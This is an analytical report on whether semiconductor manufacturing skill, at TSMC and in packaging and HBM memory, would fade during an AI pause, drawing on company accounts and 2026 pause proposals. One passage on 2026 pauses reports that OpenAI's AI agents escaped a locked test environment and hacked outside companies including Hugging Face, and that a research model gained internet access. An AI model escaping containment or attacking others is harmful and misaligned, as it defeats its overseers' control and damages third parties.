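# Would Semiconductor Manufacturing Know-How Decay During an AI Pause?

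## What an AI pause would stop, and what chip-making know-how consists of

Semiconductor manufacturers make electronic circuits on thin discs of silicon. The most demanding chips to make are the processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI), along with the main chips in phones, laptops and servers. Very few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan did 90 percent of the world's advanced chip manufacturing in 2024, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026). TSMC is a foundry, which means it makes chips that other companies design, and AI chips are now a large part of its orders. If governments or AI developers paused AI development, some of those orders might disappear. Whether chipmaking skills would then fade, and how fast, is an open question because no AI pause has lasted long enough to test it.

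The answer affects what a pause would achieve. A common objection to pausing is that better chips would accumulate in the meantime, an effect called hardware overhang. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, by the research group AI Impacts, illustrates the worry with a hypothetical five-year worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities, during which hardware keeps improving. When the ban ends completely, developers can train systems with far more computing power than before, and capabilities grow extremely fast or even jump. AI Impacts looked for the same effect in other technologies and found no examples. This is mild reassurance at best, because few technologies have been barred from advancing while one of their main inputs kept improving.

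The imagined policy is based on the assumption that chips keep getting better. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, the same budget would buy four times as much after a four-year pause in which chipmakers carried on as usual. It would buy the same amount as before if chipmakers had made no progress, and less if they had lost the ability to make their best chips cheaply. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* includes the question of whether a lab that stops making bigger training runs, and later resumes, will merely return to its old rate of progress or catch up to where it would have been. The answer depends partly on chip-making skill. Some decay in that skill may be welcome to people who want the time gained by a pause to last, but it would be a drawback for those who want AI's benefits soon afterwards.

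### From wafer to working chip

Factories called fabs make chips on 30-centimetre discs called wafers. Each generation of manufacturing technology is called a process node and is sold under a label such as "3-nanometer", which no longer matches the size of any feature on the chip. The leading edge is the newest one or two nodes in volume production, which in late 2026 are the 3- and 2-nanometer nodes.

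A wafer spends roughly three months in a leading-edge fab and goes through more than a thousand steps. Most of these steps form a loop that the fab repeats dozens of times, once for each patterned layer. A machine deposits a thin film on the wafer, sometimes a single layer of atoms at a time. Another coats the film with a light-sensitive resist, and a lithography scanner projects the layer's pattern onto it. Scanners for the finest patterns use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes them. A chemical bath then washes away part of the resist, and a plasma etches the film through the openings. Other machines fill the gaps with metal, polish the surface flat and clean it for the next round. The lower layers form the transistors and the upper ones the wiring that connects them. Each layer must line up with those beneath it to within a few nanometers.

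Between these steps, instruments measure film thickness, line width and alignment, and scan for particles. When the last layer is done, a tester touches each chip with fine needles to check its circuits. A saw then cuts the wafer into chips, and the good ones go into packages that protect them and connect them to the rest of the system. AI accelerators, the processors built for AI work, need advanced packaging, a more elaborate process that joins several chips closely in one unit. In an accelerator, it places the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

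Chipmaking is profitable only if yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, is high enough. Small error rates add up over a thousand steps. If each step ruined one chip in a thousand, only 37 percent would survive; at one in ten thousand, 90 percent would. The simplest textbook formula for yield is Y = e^(−AD), where A is the chip's area and D is the number of fatal defects per unit area. Early in a node's life, D might be 0.5 per square centimetre. A phone processor of about 1 square centimetre would then yield 61 percent, and an AI processor of 8 square centimetres less than 2 percent. If D fell to 0.1, those yields would rise to 90 and 45 percent. Real yields on large chips are higher than the formula gives, because defects cluster and because designers include spare circuits and switch off faulty blocks. But the formula shows why chipmakers prefer to start a new node with small chips,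 and why the ramp, the period in which a new process or fab raises its output and yield to normal levels, matters so much for large ones.

Engineers raise yield by finding out why chips fail and fixing the cause. Suppose tests show a ring of dead chips near the edge of many wafers. A ring suggests uneven etching or deposition, whereas a long thin arc suggests a scratch from polishing. The engineers search the fab's records for what the bad wafers have in common, perhaps one chamber of one etching machine. They cut open a dead chip, look at the cross-section in an electron microscope and find, say, a vertical connection that the metal never filled. Then they split a batch of wafers, run half with the old settings and half with new ones, and compare the results. A full test takes months, so they also run shortened sequences that contain only the suspect steps.

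Such work needs wafers. A defect that ruins one chip in ten thousand hardly shows up in a few hundred chips, and slow drift in a machine can only be detected over long runs. Production for paying customers supplies most of this evidence as a by-product, which is the basic reason to suspect that a fall in orders could slow learning. Who the customer is matters less than how many wafers are made and what is on them. Large chips with dense wiring, for example, expose some faults that don't show up in small ones.

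### Where the know-how sits

According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, each of the many processes in a fab takes substantial expertise to master and operate, and integrating them takes even more. Some of that expertise is recorded in recipes, which each list the gas flows, temperatures, pressures and times for one step. Software stores thousands of recipes along with years of measurements, and these records would survive a pause of any length.

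But a recipe is tuned to a machine in a particular condition. Chamber walls collect residue, parts wear out, and two machines of the same model can give slightly different results, so engineers keep making adjustments. Intel long had a rule, called Copy Exactly, that each new fab had to match the development fab's machines and settings, even in details that nobody could show mattered. The rule suggests that Intel doubted its documents captured everything important.

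Chipmakers' suppliers hold some of the knowledge. Equipment makers station engineers in their customers' fabs, and chemical suppliers know how to hold impurities to a few parts per trillion. If these suppliers lost enough business to lay off the people with this knowledge, a foundry would lose expertise it relies on even if it kept all its own employees.

The rest of the know-how is held by teams and individuals. A change in an etching step alters what the polishing step has to do, and somebody must know that and know whom to tell. Tacit knowledge is skill gained through practice that documents do not fully record, such as the ability to recognise a pattern of defects from a similar case six years earlier. It lasts while people stay and keep practising. A fab that makes chips for phone makers keeps its staff in practice at nearly everything described above, but staff at an idle fab do not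 get that practice, however good the fab's archive is.

A pause could affect three chip-making abilities at different speeds. The first is running an established node, which requires a steady flow of wafers, maintained machines and experienced staff. Orders from any industry can sustain this if there are enough of them.

Developing the next node requires money years before any sales, new machines from suppliers, a research team with recent experience and a customer to pay for the first output. TSMC's move from 3 to 2 nanometers changed the shape of the transistor from an upright fin to a stack of thin sheets, and engineers had to work out much of the etching and filling again. A cut in orders would threaten this ability by shrinking budgets well before engineers lost any knowledge.

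Some manufacturing steps are used mainly for AI chips, especially advanced packaging for accelerators and HBM stacking. Phone and laptop orders would do much less to keep manufacturers in practice at these steps.

### Three kinds of pause, and who has proposed them

How much chip-making a pause would affect depends on what it forbids. A training-only pause stops developers from building new frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, but companies keep using existing models and buying chips to run them. An AI chip halt stops orders for AI accelerators but lets fabs keep serving all their other customers. A fab limit restricts leading-edge manufacturing for all customers.

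AI companies' self-imposed pauses in 2026 affected only training and were short. OpenAI stopped training after its AI agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including the AI-model platform Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported in mid-August that the company was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again after a research model gained limited internet access in September. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

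Its rival Anthropic chose to delay the pretraining of its next frontier model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Anthropic also set itself an experimental 14-day wait after training each new model before using it to research the capabilities of the next.

We can't learn much about fabs from any of this. A wafer that entered production when OpenAI stopped training in September was still months from being a finished chip when training resumed. Chip buyers place orders well ahead, and a stop of a few weeks gives them little reason to cancel.

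The best-known proposals of 2026 would also leave fabs mostly alone. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but did not ask for a slowdown now. *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (MLex, 2026) quotes the statement as referring to technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

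In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, followed with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and that their governments then seek coordination with authoritarian states. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this reason seems to be about an American pause without China, and would like Amodei to say whether he would want a pause that included everyone.

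In the November essay, Amodei proposes letting regulators block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safety measures, and he prefers this to caps on computing power, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Such a rule would not limit how many chips a company could buy. He does want to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. But equipment controls hold back fabs only in the targeted country, and their purpose is to preserve a lead over it.

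A much stricter plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a halt led by the United States and China that could last decades. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, which some 2025 models already exceeded, and would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in monitored facilities.

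Yet chip production would continue under this draft. Inspectors would track each AI chip from fabrication through packaging to installation in a declared data center, and a plant would have to stop making AI chips only if this tracking was infeasible or not in place. Member states could freely trade other advanced chips among themselves. Scher and colleagues want production to continue because of the benefits of running existing AI models. They add that AI chips typically last only a few years, so even a world without new frontier models would need replacements.

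Two provisions could still restrict chipmaking. The treaty's executive council could cap yearly output of AI chips at a level that allows for replacement and "modest expansion for approved applications". The cap is optional, but a low one would bring a training-only pause close to a halt in AI chip production. The draft also requires the council's consensus to transfer AI chip manufacturing equipment between member states, but it does not restrict equipment for other advanced chips. An EUV scanner can pattern both kinds of chip, and the draft leaves the exact definitions to an annex. A strict reading could therefore slow delivery of the machines the next node depends on, even to a fab that would use them for phone chips.

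Scher and colleagues do consider banning all production of new AI chips, as a fallback if monitoring or preventing smuggling proved infeasible. Inspectors would then check that plants had either closed or were making only non-AI chips. The latter would be an AI chip halt, and they think inspectors could tell the two kinds of chip apart. Some of the same processes produce smartphone chips, but current AI chips are easy to identify by their large HBM capacity and specialised arithmetic units. A moratorium on new data centers is a politically closer route to a partial halt. Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* in July that the push for one was going mainstream in the Democratic Party. Buyers would need far fewer accelerators if no new data centers were being built, though existing sites could still replace their old accelerators.

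A limit on fabs has the least support. Scher and colleagues come closest to it when they discuss decommissioning both existing chips and the chip supply chain, but they choose the more permissive plan.

### What people have argued about fabs and pauses

Little has been written directly on whether a pause would erode fab expertise. Scher and colleagues, in weighing decommissioning, estimate that a country might afterwards need "a decade or more" to build the AI infrastructure for superintelligence. They present this as an advantage because it would give other countries time to intervene. They give no calculation for the estimate, and it covers deliberate dismantling, in which the machines are gone as well as the teams. It is therefore weak evidence about skill loss in a fab that stays open.

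The overhang debate bears on this question because it raises the issue of demand. A chipmaker that expands cautiously even when customers cannot get enough chips may become more cautious if its largest customers stop ordering, and may delay research on the next node. This is a danger mainly in an AI chip halt. There is less reason to worry about a training-only pause, because a cap on the largest training runs would not affect the use of current models or the purchase of chips to run them, and because the pace of hardware progress depends on scarce experts and suppliers as well as on demand.

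Rakesh Kumar, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Illinois, comes closest to a full argument that advanced chipmaking depends on AI. In *AI helped save the chip industry*, Kumar (2025) writes that a new manufacturing process costs billions of dollars to develop, a new plant can cost tens of billions, and the gains in performance are shrinking. He adds that customers outside AI are not keen to pay more for chips, and that the technologies in today's AI processors are of limited use for other purposes. In his account, AI's economic promise has justified the high prices and delayed the point at which the industry must face these problems. If that promise fades and nothing else persuades people to invest, he writes, "advanced chipmaking will become unsustainable".

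Kumar was writing about a bust. The signs of stalling progress that he cited in July 2025 have not held up; Amodei's September essay describes AI as advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. Kumar's reasoning about costs does not depend on that forecast, however, and an AI chip halt would test it. A pause with an expected end would give investors a reason to keep teams and plants ready, whereas after a bust they would have lost faith in AI. But a legal halt could cut orders more suddenly and completely than a bust would.

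Kumar predicts a loss of investment, which threatens the development of new nodes far more than the running of old ones. A fab that has already paid for its machines can keep selling 3-nanometer chips to phone makers at prices too low to finance the next generation. Whether phone makers would buy enough to keep the fab busy, and whether they would also pay for the next generation, depends on what share of leading-edge chips they already buy.

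## Who buys leading-edge chips: the evidence of company accounts

TSMC reports its revenue by node and by product type every quarter. Because it dominates leading-edge manufacturing, its accounts are the best public evidence of how far that manufacturing depends on AI. AI accelerators fall under high-performance computing (HPC), a category that also includes other large processors. *TSMC kârda rekor kırdı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Dünya, gives the breakdown for the third quarter of 2026 and the product shares for a year earlier. The revenue total and node shares for the 2025 quarter come from TSMC (2025). Multiplying total revenue by each product group's share gives the dollar amounts.

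| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $33.10 billion | $46.72 billion |
| HPC | 57% ($18.9 billion) | 68% ($31.8 billion) |
| Smartphones | 30% ($9.9 billion) | 21% ($9.8 billion) |
| Everything else | 13% ($4.3 billion) | 11% ($5.1 billion) |
| 2-nanometer, share of wafer revenue | none | 8% |
| 3-nanometer | 23% | 33% |
| 5-nanometer | 37% | 28% |
| 7-nanometer | 14% | 10% |

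TSMC's phone revenue hardly changed in a year, at about $9.9 billion, while its HPC revenue grew by about $13 billion and accounted for nearly 95 percent of the company's growth. Phone makers may even have bought fewer wafers. TSMC told investors in its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that 2-nanometer capacity costs substantially more to build than the same amount of 3-nanometer capacity. Phone processors move to each new node early, so the same $9.9 billion probably buys fewer, more expensive wafers after each move.

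### What would remain without AI orders

If every HPC order vanished, TSMC would be left with about $15 billion in revenue a quarter. Its total revenue was last that low in the third quarter of 2021, at $14.9 billion, though it fell to $15.7 billion in one quarter of the 2023 slump. In late 2021 TSMC was making 5-nanometer chips in large numbers, earning even more from 7-nanometer chips, and preparing the 3-nanometer node that entered volume production at the end of 2022. By the low point of 2023 it was running 3-nanometer lines and developing 2-nanometer technology.

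TSMC has raised its prices since 2021, which complicates the comparison because $15 billion now buys less output. The company publishes no price list. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that customers could not survive sudden fourfold or fivefold increases, which rules out very large rises but leaves a wide range. If a wafer on an unchanged node costs 25 percent more than in 2021, $15 billion today is worth $12 billion at the old prices. TSMC's revenue was about $12 billion in the third quarter of 2020, when it recorded its first 5-nanometer sales and its engineers were already working on 3-nanometer. If prices have risen by 50 percent, $15 billion today is worth $10 billion at the old prices, which is about what TSMC earned in revenue in the first quarter of 2020, just before 5-nanometer volume production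 began.

Under any of these assumptions, TSMC without HPC would be about as large as it was in 2020, when it was running the leading-edge node of the day and developing the next one. This suggests that it could keep running the leading edge. It is weaker evidence that TSMC could keep developing new nodes, because each node costs more to develop than the one before, and because TSMC in 2020 was spending in the expectation of growth, while a company that had just lost two-thirds of its sales would plan differently.

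Changes in revenue also overstate changes in physical output, which is what gives engineers their practice. TSMC shipped 4.476 million wafers in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026), from the German technology site Hardwareluxx. It shipped about 3.6 million in the third quarter of 2021. Revenue tripled over those five years, but wafer shipments rose by less than a quarter. Most of the revenue growth came from more expensive wafers, which HPC customers buy in large numbers. If those customers left, TSMC would lose a much smaller share of its wafers than of its revenue, and the loss would fall mostly on the newest nodes.

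Removing all of HPC also overstates the effect of an AI chip halt. TSMC's category includes PCs, tablets, game consoles, servers and base stations, among other products, so a laptop processor counts even if its owner never runs an AI model on it. Apple's laptop and tablet chips also count, although they share much of their design with its phone chips. Nobody has proposed a pause that would stop production of those Apple chips.

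TSMC disclosed in January 2026 that AI accelerators brought in a "high-teens" percentage of its 2025 revenue. HPC as a whole brought in 58 percent, so accelerators made up a little under a third of HPC revenue. TSMC has not given a more recent figure for accelerators. When an analyst asked in July for an update to the growth forecast, Wei declined to give a number and said only that demand was stronger than the company had previously indicated.

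Accelerators' share of TSMC's revenue in 2026 can still be roughly estimated. TSMC's revenue in 2025 was $122 billion, so accelerators brought in about $22 billion. In January, TSMC forecast that accelerator revenue would grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage a year between 2024 and 2029, a pace that would bring it to about $35 billion in 2026. According to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026), TSMC now expects total revenue to rise by 44 percent this year, which would make it about $176 billion. Accelerators would then account for a fifth of the total, or a quarter if their sales doubled from 2025.

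But that figure leaves out some AI-related chips. According to Wei, quoted in On Energy's *TSMC's AI Accelerator Revenue Set to Skyrocket*, TSMC's accelerator category covers the graphics processors and custom chips that train and run AI models in data centers, and the controllers for their stacked memory. An AI data center also needs ordinary processors (CPUs) to manage the accelerators, and switches to connect them. Wei said in January that so-called non-AI products such as networking chips are in fact related to AI, and in July that AI agents were making CPUs prominent in data centers again. If accelerator orders stopped, many of the orders for these other chips would stop too.

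The accounts don't separate these chips from the rest of HPC, but HPC revenue from before the AI boom allows a rough estimate. HPC revenue was about $8 billion in the third quarter of 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. If ordinary computing still brings in that much, about $24 billion of the latest quarter's HPC revenue is related to AI. The true figure may be lower, because prices and the number of ordinary servers have risen since 2022.

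| Orders that stop | Quarterly revenue lost | Quarterly revenue left | When TSMC's total was last that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators only | $9–12 billion | $35–37 billion | Early 2026 |
| All chips for AI data centers (crude estimate) | about $24 billion | about $23 billion | Third quarter of 2024 |
| All HPC | about $32 billion | about $15 billion | Third quarter of 2021 |

An AI chip halt would fall between the first two rows. TSMC's revenue would return to its level of several months to two years earlier, when the company was already selling 3-nanometer chips in volume and had nearly finished developing 2-nanometer ones. However, it would have far more fabs to fill than it did then, because it has kept building them.

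### Which customers launch a new node

Revenue totals don't show who buys the first wafers, the ones engineers use to raise a new node's yield.

Phone makers have usually been the first buyers of leading-edge chips. The table compares the first prominent phone processors on three TSMC nodes with the first data-center accelerators from Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, on the same nodes or variants of them.

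| Node | First phone processors | Nvidia's first data-center accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| 7-nanometer | Apple A12 and Huawei Kirin 980, 2018 | A100, 2020 |
| 5-nanometer | Apple A14 and Huawei Kirin 9000, 2020 | H100, 2022 |
| 3-nanometer | Apple A17 Pro, 2023 | Rubin, 2026 |

Nvidia followed the phone makers by two or three years each time. Its rival AMD was sometimes quicker, with a 7-nanometer accelerator in late 2018 and a 3-nanometer one in 2025. Designers of bitcoin-mining chips were also among the earliest 7-nanometer customers. But the large, regular orders came from phone makers, partly because phone chips are small and small chips yield better on an immature node. Phone makers also release new models every autumn and sell tens of millions of them, so a foundry knows well in advance when it must be ready and roughly how many wafers it will sell.

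The pattern is weaker at 2-nanometer. AMD announced in April 2025 that its Venice server processor was the first HPC design to reach the trial-chip stage on the node, and it later chose 2-nanometer for parts of its MI450 accelerators. MediaTek announced a 2-nanometer phone processor in September 2025, with devices to follow about a year later. Apple, the lead customer at the three previous nodes, was widely expected to take much of the early output again. TSMC has attributed strong demand for the node to both smartphones and HPC. The node's share of TSMC's wafer revenue rose from 3 to 8 percent in the third quarter of 2026, when phone makers stock up for their autumn launches, but HPC revenue also grew faster than phone revenue that quarter. The accounts don't show whether phones or HPC did more to fill the first 2-nanometer lines.

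TSMC plans volume production of A14, the generation after 2-nanometer, in 2028 and reports strong interest from both smartphone and high-performance computing (HPC) customers. It planned to start volume production of A16 earlier, in the second half of 2026. A16 is a relative of the 2-nanometer node that delivers power through the back of the wafer, and TSMC describes it as best suited to particular HPC products with complex wiring and heavy power needs. An AI chip halt would remove many of A16's likely buyers. Server processors could still use it, but engineers would get little practice with it from making phone chips.

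Apple could be the first customer for a new node and launch it at the scale of 2020, but it wouldn't necessarily pay its full cost. In recent years, TSMC has been able to count on AI customers arriving two or three years later and filling the same fabs for years. Without them, the first customer would matter more to TSMC and would probably bargain harder.

### Do AI chips use much manufacturing capacity?

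The consultancy Deloitte (2026) argues that a fall in AI demand would do little harm to fabs. It estimates that AI chips will bring in about half of the chip industry's revenue in 2026 but make up less than 0.2 percent of the chips sold. It reasons that because AI chips use only a small part of manufacturing capacity, fabs would probably not go idle if AI chip volumes fell. It does expect trouble for some makers of packaging, memory, power and communications chips.

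The number of chips sold is a poor guide to the fab capacity they use, which depends on how many wafers they take up and on which node. Most of the roughly one trillion chips sold each year are tiny parts that cost a few cents, and thousands of them fit on one wafer. (Deloitte's percentage also looks like an error, because its estimate of 20 million AI chips out of 1.05 trillion is about 0.002 percent.)

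Figures in Deloitte's notes allow a better test. The leading AI chip company has secured about 800,000 wafers for its main chip in 2026, at about 20 chips per wafer, and has roughly 80 percent of the market. That implies the whole industry uses about one million wafers a year for AI chips. The 20 chips per wafer may refer to wafers used in packaging, since an ordinary wafer holds about 60 of the largest processors, but the total would still be about the same. One million wafers at 20 chips each gives 20 million accelerators. A current accelerator typically joins two of the largest processors, so these would need 40 million processors. At 60 to a wafer, with a third lost to defects, making them would also take about one million wafers.

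One million wafers is around 1 percent of the world's annual output of silicon wafers, counting smaller ones by area, and less than 6 percent of what TSMC ships in a year at its current rate. Deloitte is right that accelerators use little of the chip industry's total capacity, and little even of TSMC's.

The result is quite different at the advanced nodes. TSMC makes current accelerators almost entirely on its 5-nanometer and newer nodes. These nodes brought in 69 percent of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $28 billion after excluding an estimated 13 percent of company revenue for packaging and other services. If accelerators earned TSMC $9–12 billion that quarter, including about $3 billion for packaging, their wafers accounted for between a fifth and a third of revenue from those nodes. The CPUs and network chips in AI data centers would add to that share. Losing the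 accelerator orders would not close TSMC's best fabs, but those orders take up a substantial part of the fabs' capacity.

The change has been abrupt on the two newest nodes. The same method puts TSMC's revenue from 3-nanometer wafers at about $7 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Its phone revenue was $9.9 billion, so phones could in principle have accounted for all the 3-nanometer revenue. A year later, the 3- and 2-nanometer nodes together earned about $17 billion, while phone revenue was still just under $10 billion. Phones could then account for at most 60 percent of that revenue, and the real share must be lower because many phone chips come from older nodes.

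These figures are partly encouraging. If two-thirds of phone revenue now comes from the two newest nodes, phones alone bring in about as much leading-edge revenue as TSMC earned from all its 3-nanometer customers in the autumn of 2025, when it was running that node successfully. Falling back to that level of business would hurt profits badly, but engineers would still work with a great many wafers, although fewer with very large chips. Gaming graphics cards could replace some of those large chips, since the biggest gaming processors are almost as large as those in accelerators.

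### How far other buyers could fill the gap

The calculations so far hold phone, PC and console orders constant. But these orders would probably rise after an AI chip halt, because the AI boom has been making other electronics more expensive.

The clearest evidence comes from memory chips, where makers shifted capacity towards AI systems and consumer memory ran short. Deloitte reports that prices rose about fourfold between September and November 2025. Forecasts for 2026 phone and PC sales switched from growth to decline. In October 2026, TSMC's Wei again warned that rising component prices were straining consumer and other price-sensitive markets, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44% AI 需求強勁、2奈米加速放量* (2026).

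A halt would reverse some of this by making memory cheaper. Phones and PCs would then cost less, and people would buy more of them. Each one needs a processor, so TSMC would regain part of the demand that AI has displaced, without having to cut its own prices.

It is less clear that phone makers have been unable to get leading-edge wafers. Wei said in January that TSMC was trying hard to narrow the gap between supply and demand for phone and PC customers as well. But he said these customers had not changed their behaviour, because TSMC supplies mostly high-end phones, whose buyers care less about memory prices. Phone revenue fell by 4 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and rose by 10 percent in the third. The phone market seems to have stopped growing in a year of shortages, and there is little sign that many phone makers are waiting for wafers.

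Even the shortage may be smaller than it looks. Wei told investors in July that he believed each customer's forecast, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". Each company plans to win, and they can't all do so. TSMC therefore marks down the sum of their forecasts and sends people to check whether the data centers meant for its chips are being built. If AI orders stopped, some of the unmet demand among other buyers might also turn out to exist only in optimistic forecasts.

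TSMC has some physical flexibility in what it makes. Its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometer lines can support one another to some degree, and it has been converting 5-nanometer machines to make 3-nanometer chips. It also divides scarce wafers among CPUs, graphics processors and custom AI chips, which all use the same leading-edge technologies. If a line loses an order for AI accelerators, it can make laptop processors on the same node without new machines.

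TSMC could also cut its prices substantially. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 66.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Production cost it about $34 for every $100 of sales, so with full fabs it could halve its prices and still cover those costs, including wear on machines it has already bought. Emptier fabs would raise the cost of each wafer, so TSMC would have less room to cut prices when it needed to. A foundry that sold wafers near cost would also have little money left for the next node, which is the difficulty Kumar described.

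But the volumes to replace are large. About 640 phone processors of one square centimetre fit on a wafer, and perhaps 580 work on a mature node. To take over the million wafers a year that accelerators now use, phone makers would need nearly 600 million additional advanced processors a year. The world buys about 1.2 billion smartphones a year, and many of those already have an advanced chip. Cheaper chips will not make people buy 50% more phones, so most of the increase would have to come from mid-priced phones moving to newer nodes sooner, which would leave production lines idle on older nodes.

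PCs, consoles, cars and ordinary servers would help. The world buys fewer than 300 million PCs a year, but their processors are often larger than those in phones. Some PC designs that now use older nodes would move to newer ones if the price fell far enough. However, Intel makes some of its own PC chips, so TSMC could win all of this business only by taking some from Intel, which would then lose practice.

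New designs would also take time. TSMC says it now works with customers at least two to three years before production, and Wei said that ramping up an approved product takes another one to two years. During the first year or two of a halt, extra orders could therefore come only from products that already existed or were nearly finished. A phone maker could order more of its current processor within months, but it could not move a mid-priced model from 5-nanometer to 2-nanometer by the following season. A short halt would end before most of the substitution began. In a long halt, substitution would fill much more of the gap, but only after the fabs had gone through a period of low orders.

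Meanwhile the gap would grow. TSMC plans to more than double the output of its 2-nanometer family in 2027 to meet demand from both phones and AI. It could delay fabs that are still under construction, but newly equipped ones would add to the capacity that needs buyers. Other customers would therefore probably take up part of the freed capacity, but fabs would probably still run well below full for some time. This would threaten TSMC's margins and expansion long before it threatened its ability to make 3-nanometer chips.

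### The quarter with a pause in it

TSMC's revenue rose by 16 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, when some AI laboratories paused part of their training. Its revenue from high-performance computing rose by 22 percent. In October, after those pauses, the company forecast a further rise of about 14 percent for the fourth quarter.

Foundries may still be vulnerable to pauses. These pauses were short and affected only training, and most of the chips that TSMC sold in the third quarter were already in production or on order before any laboratory stopped training.

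Zavier Wong, a market analyst at the brokerage eToro, however, says in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) that chipmakers "would feel it quickly" if the largest buyers paced their spending, perhaps because laboratories were developing new models more slowly. He doesn't estimate how much spending depends on new models. TSMC's accounts don't show this either, because the company reports chips for training and chips for running finished models as a single figure. Many accelerators can do both jobs, so a cloud company that had bought them for training could use them to serve customers instead. A long training-only pause would therefore reduce orders only to the extent that buyers ran out of other uses for the chips, or came to doubt that today's models could earn back the cost of more data centers.

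## The work that depends most on AI orders: packaging, stacked memory and the next process node

During an AI chip halt, phone and PC orders would keep leading-edge fabs doing a good part of their present work, but would provide much less work for the packaging and memory plants that complete an AI accelerator. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used only about 12 percent of the world's 3- to 5-nanometer wafers in 2025, but more than 90 percent of its CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If those orders stopped, most of the people who do this packaging and memory work would be unable to keep practising it.

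### How a CoWoS package goes together

CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) links a processor to the memory beside it through an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring that carries far more connections than a circuit board could. Older interposers are single pieces of silicon, which are hard to make in large sizes. Most new accelerators use a version called CoWoS-L, which embeds small silicon bridges in moulded resin. DigiTimes, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, expects CoWoS-L's share to reach 75 percent by the end of 2026.

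Machines first set the bridges on a temporary carrier wafer, mould resin around them and build copper wiring on top. A placement machine then lowers tested processors and finished HBM stacks onto the wiring, lining up tens of thousands of tiny solder bumps with matching pads. An oven melts the solder. Liquid resin flows between the bumps and hardens, more resin encases the chips, and a grinder levels the top. The plant then removes the carrier, adds larger solder bumps underneath and saws the wafer into modules. It solders each module to a small multilayer circuit board called a substrate, fits a stiffening frame or lid, and tests the result.

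Heat causes much of the trouble in packaging. Silicon, resin and circuit board expand by different amounts, so a large module bends in the oven and some bumps near its edges may never touch their pads. Air pockets in the resin can later crack a joint. A single failure is expensive because by this stage the package contains all the other parts that worked. If a package holds two processors and eight memory stacks, and each of the ten parts joins correctly 99.8 percent of the time, about 98 percent of packages will be good. Each of the others may waste both processors and all eight stacks.

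TSMC has reached about that level. *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026) reports yields above 98 percent for packages 5.5 times the largest area that a lithography scanner can expose at once, or about 47 square centimetres. For 2028, TSMC plans packages of 14 times that area with up to 20 HBM stacks. At most five of these fit on a wafer. At the same success rate per part, yield for a package with 24 parts would drop to 95 percent, and the rate would probably be worse at first because bigger packages bend more. A halt would therefore interrupt learning on the new sizes as well as practice on the present one.

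### How memory makers build HBM

HBM is a stack of DRAM chips on top of a base chip that handles communication with the processor. DRAM is the same basic kind of memory that PCs and phones use. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM. They start with DRAM wafers, etch thousands of narrow holes into each chip and fill the holes with copper so that signals can pass vertically through the silicon. After gluing the wafer to a carrier, they grind it to less than 0.05 millimetres thick. They then test the chips, cut them from the wafer and stack 8, 12 or 16 of them.

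SK Hynix joins the layers by melting the solder in the whole stack at once, then forcing liquid resin into the gaps. Samsung and Micron have instead put a film between the layers and pressed each chip down with heat, so that the film seals the gap as the solder joins. With either method, thin chips can crack or curl, and dust can hold two layers apart.

If each layer of a 12-chip stack succeeds 99 percent of the time, 89 percent of the stacks work. With 16 layers, 85 percent do. Testing chips beforehand removes the bad ones but can't catch damage caused by stacking. Spare connections let manufacturers save some faulty stacks, but a badly joined layer in the middle usually ruins the good memory around it.

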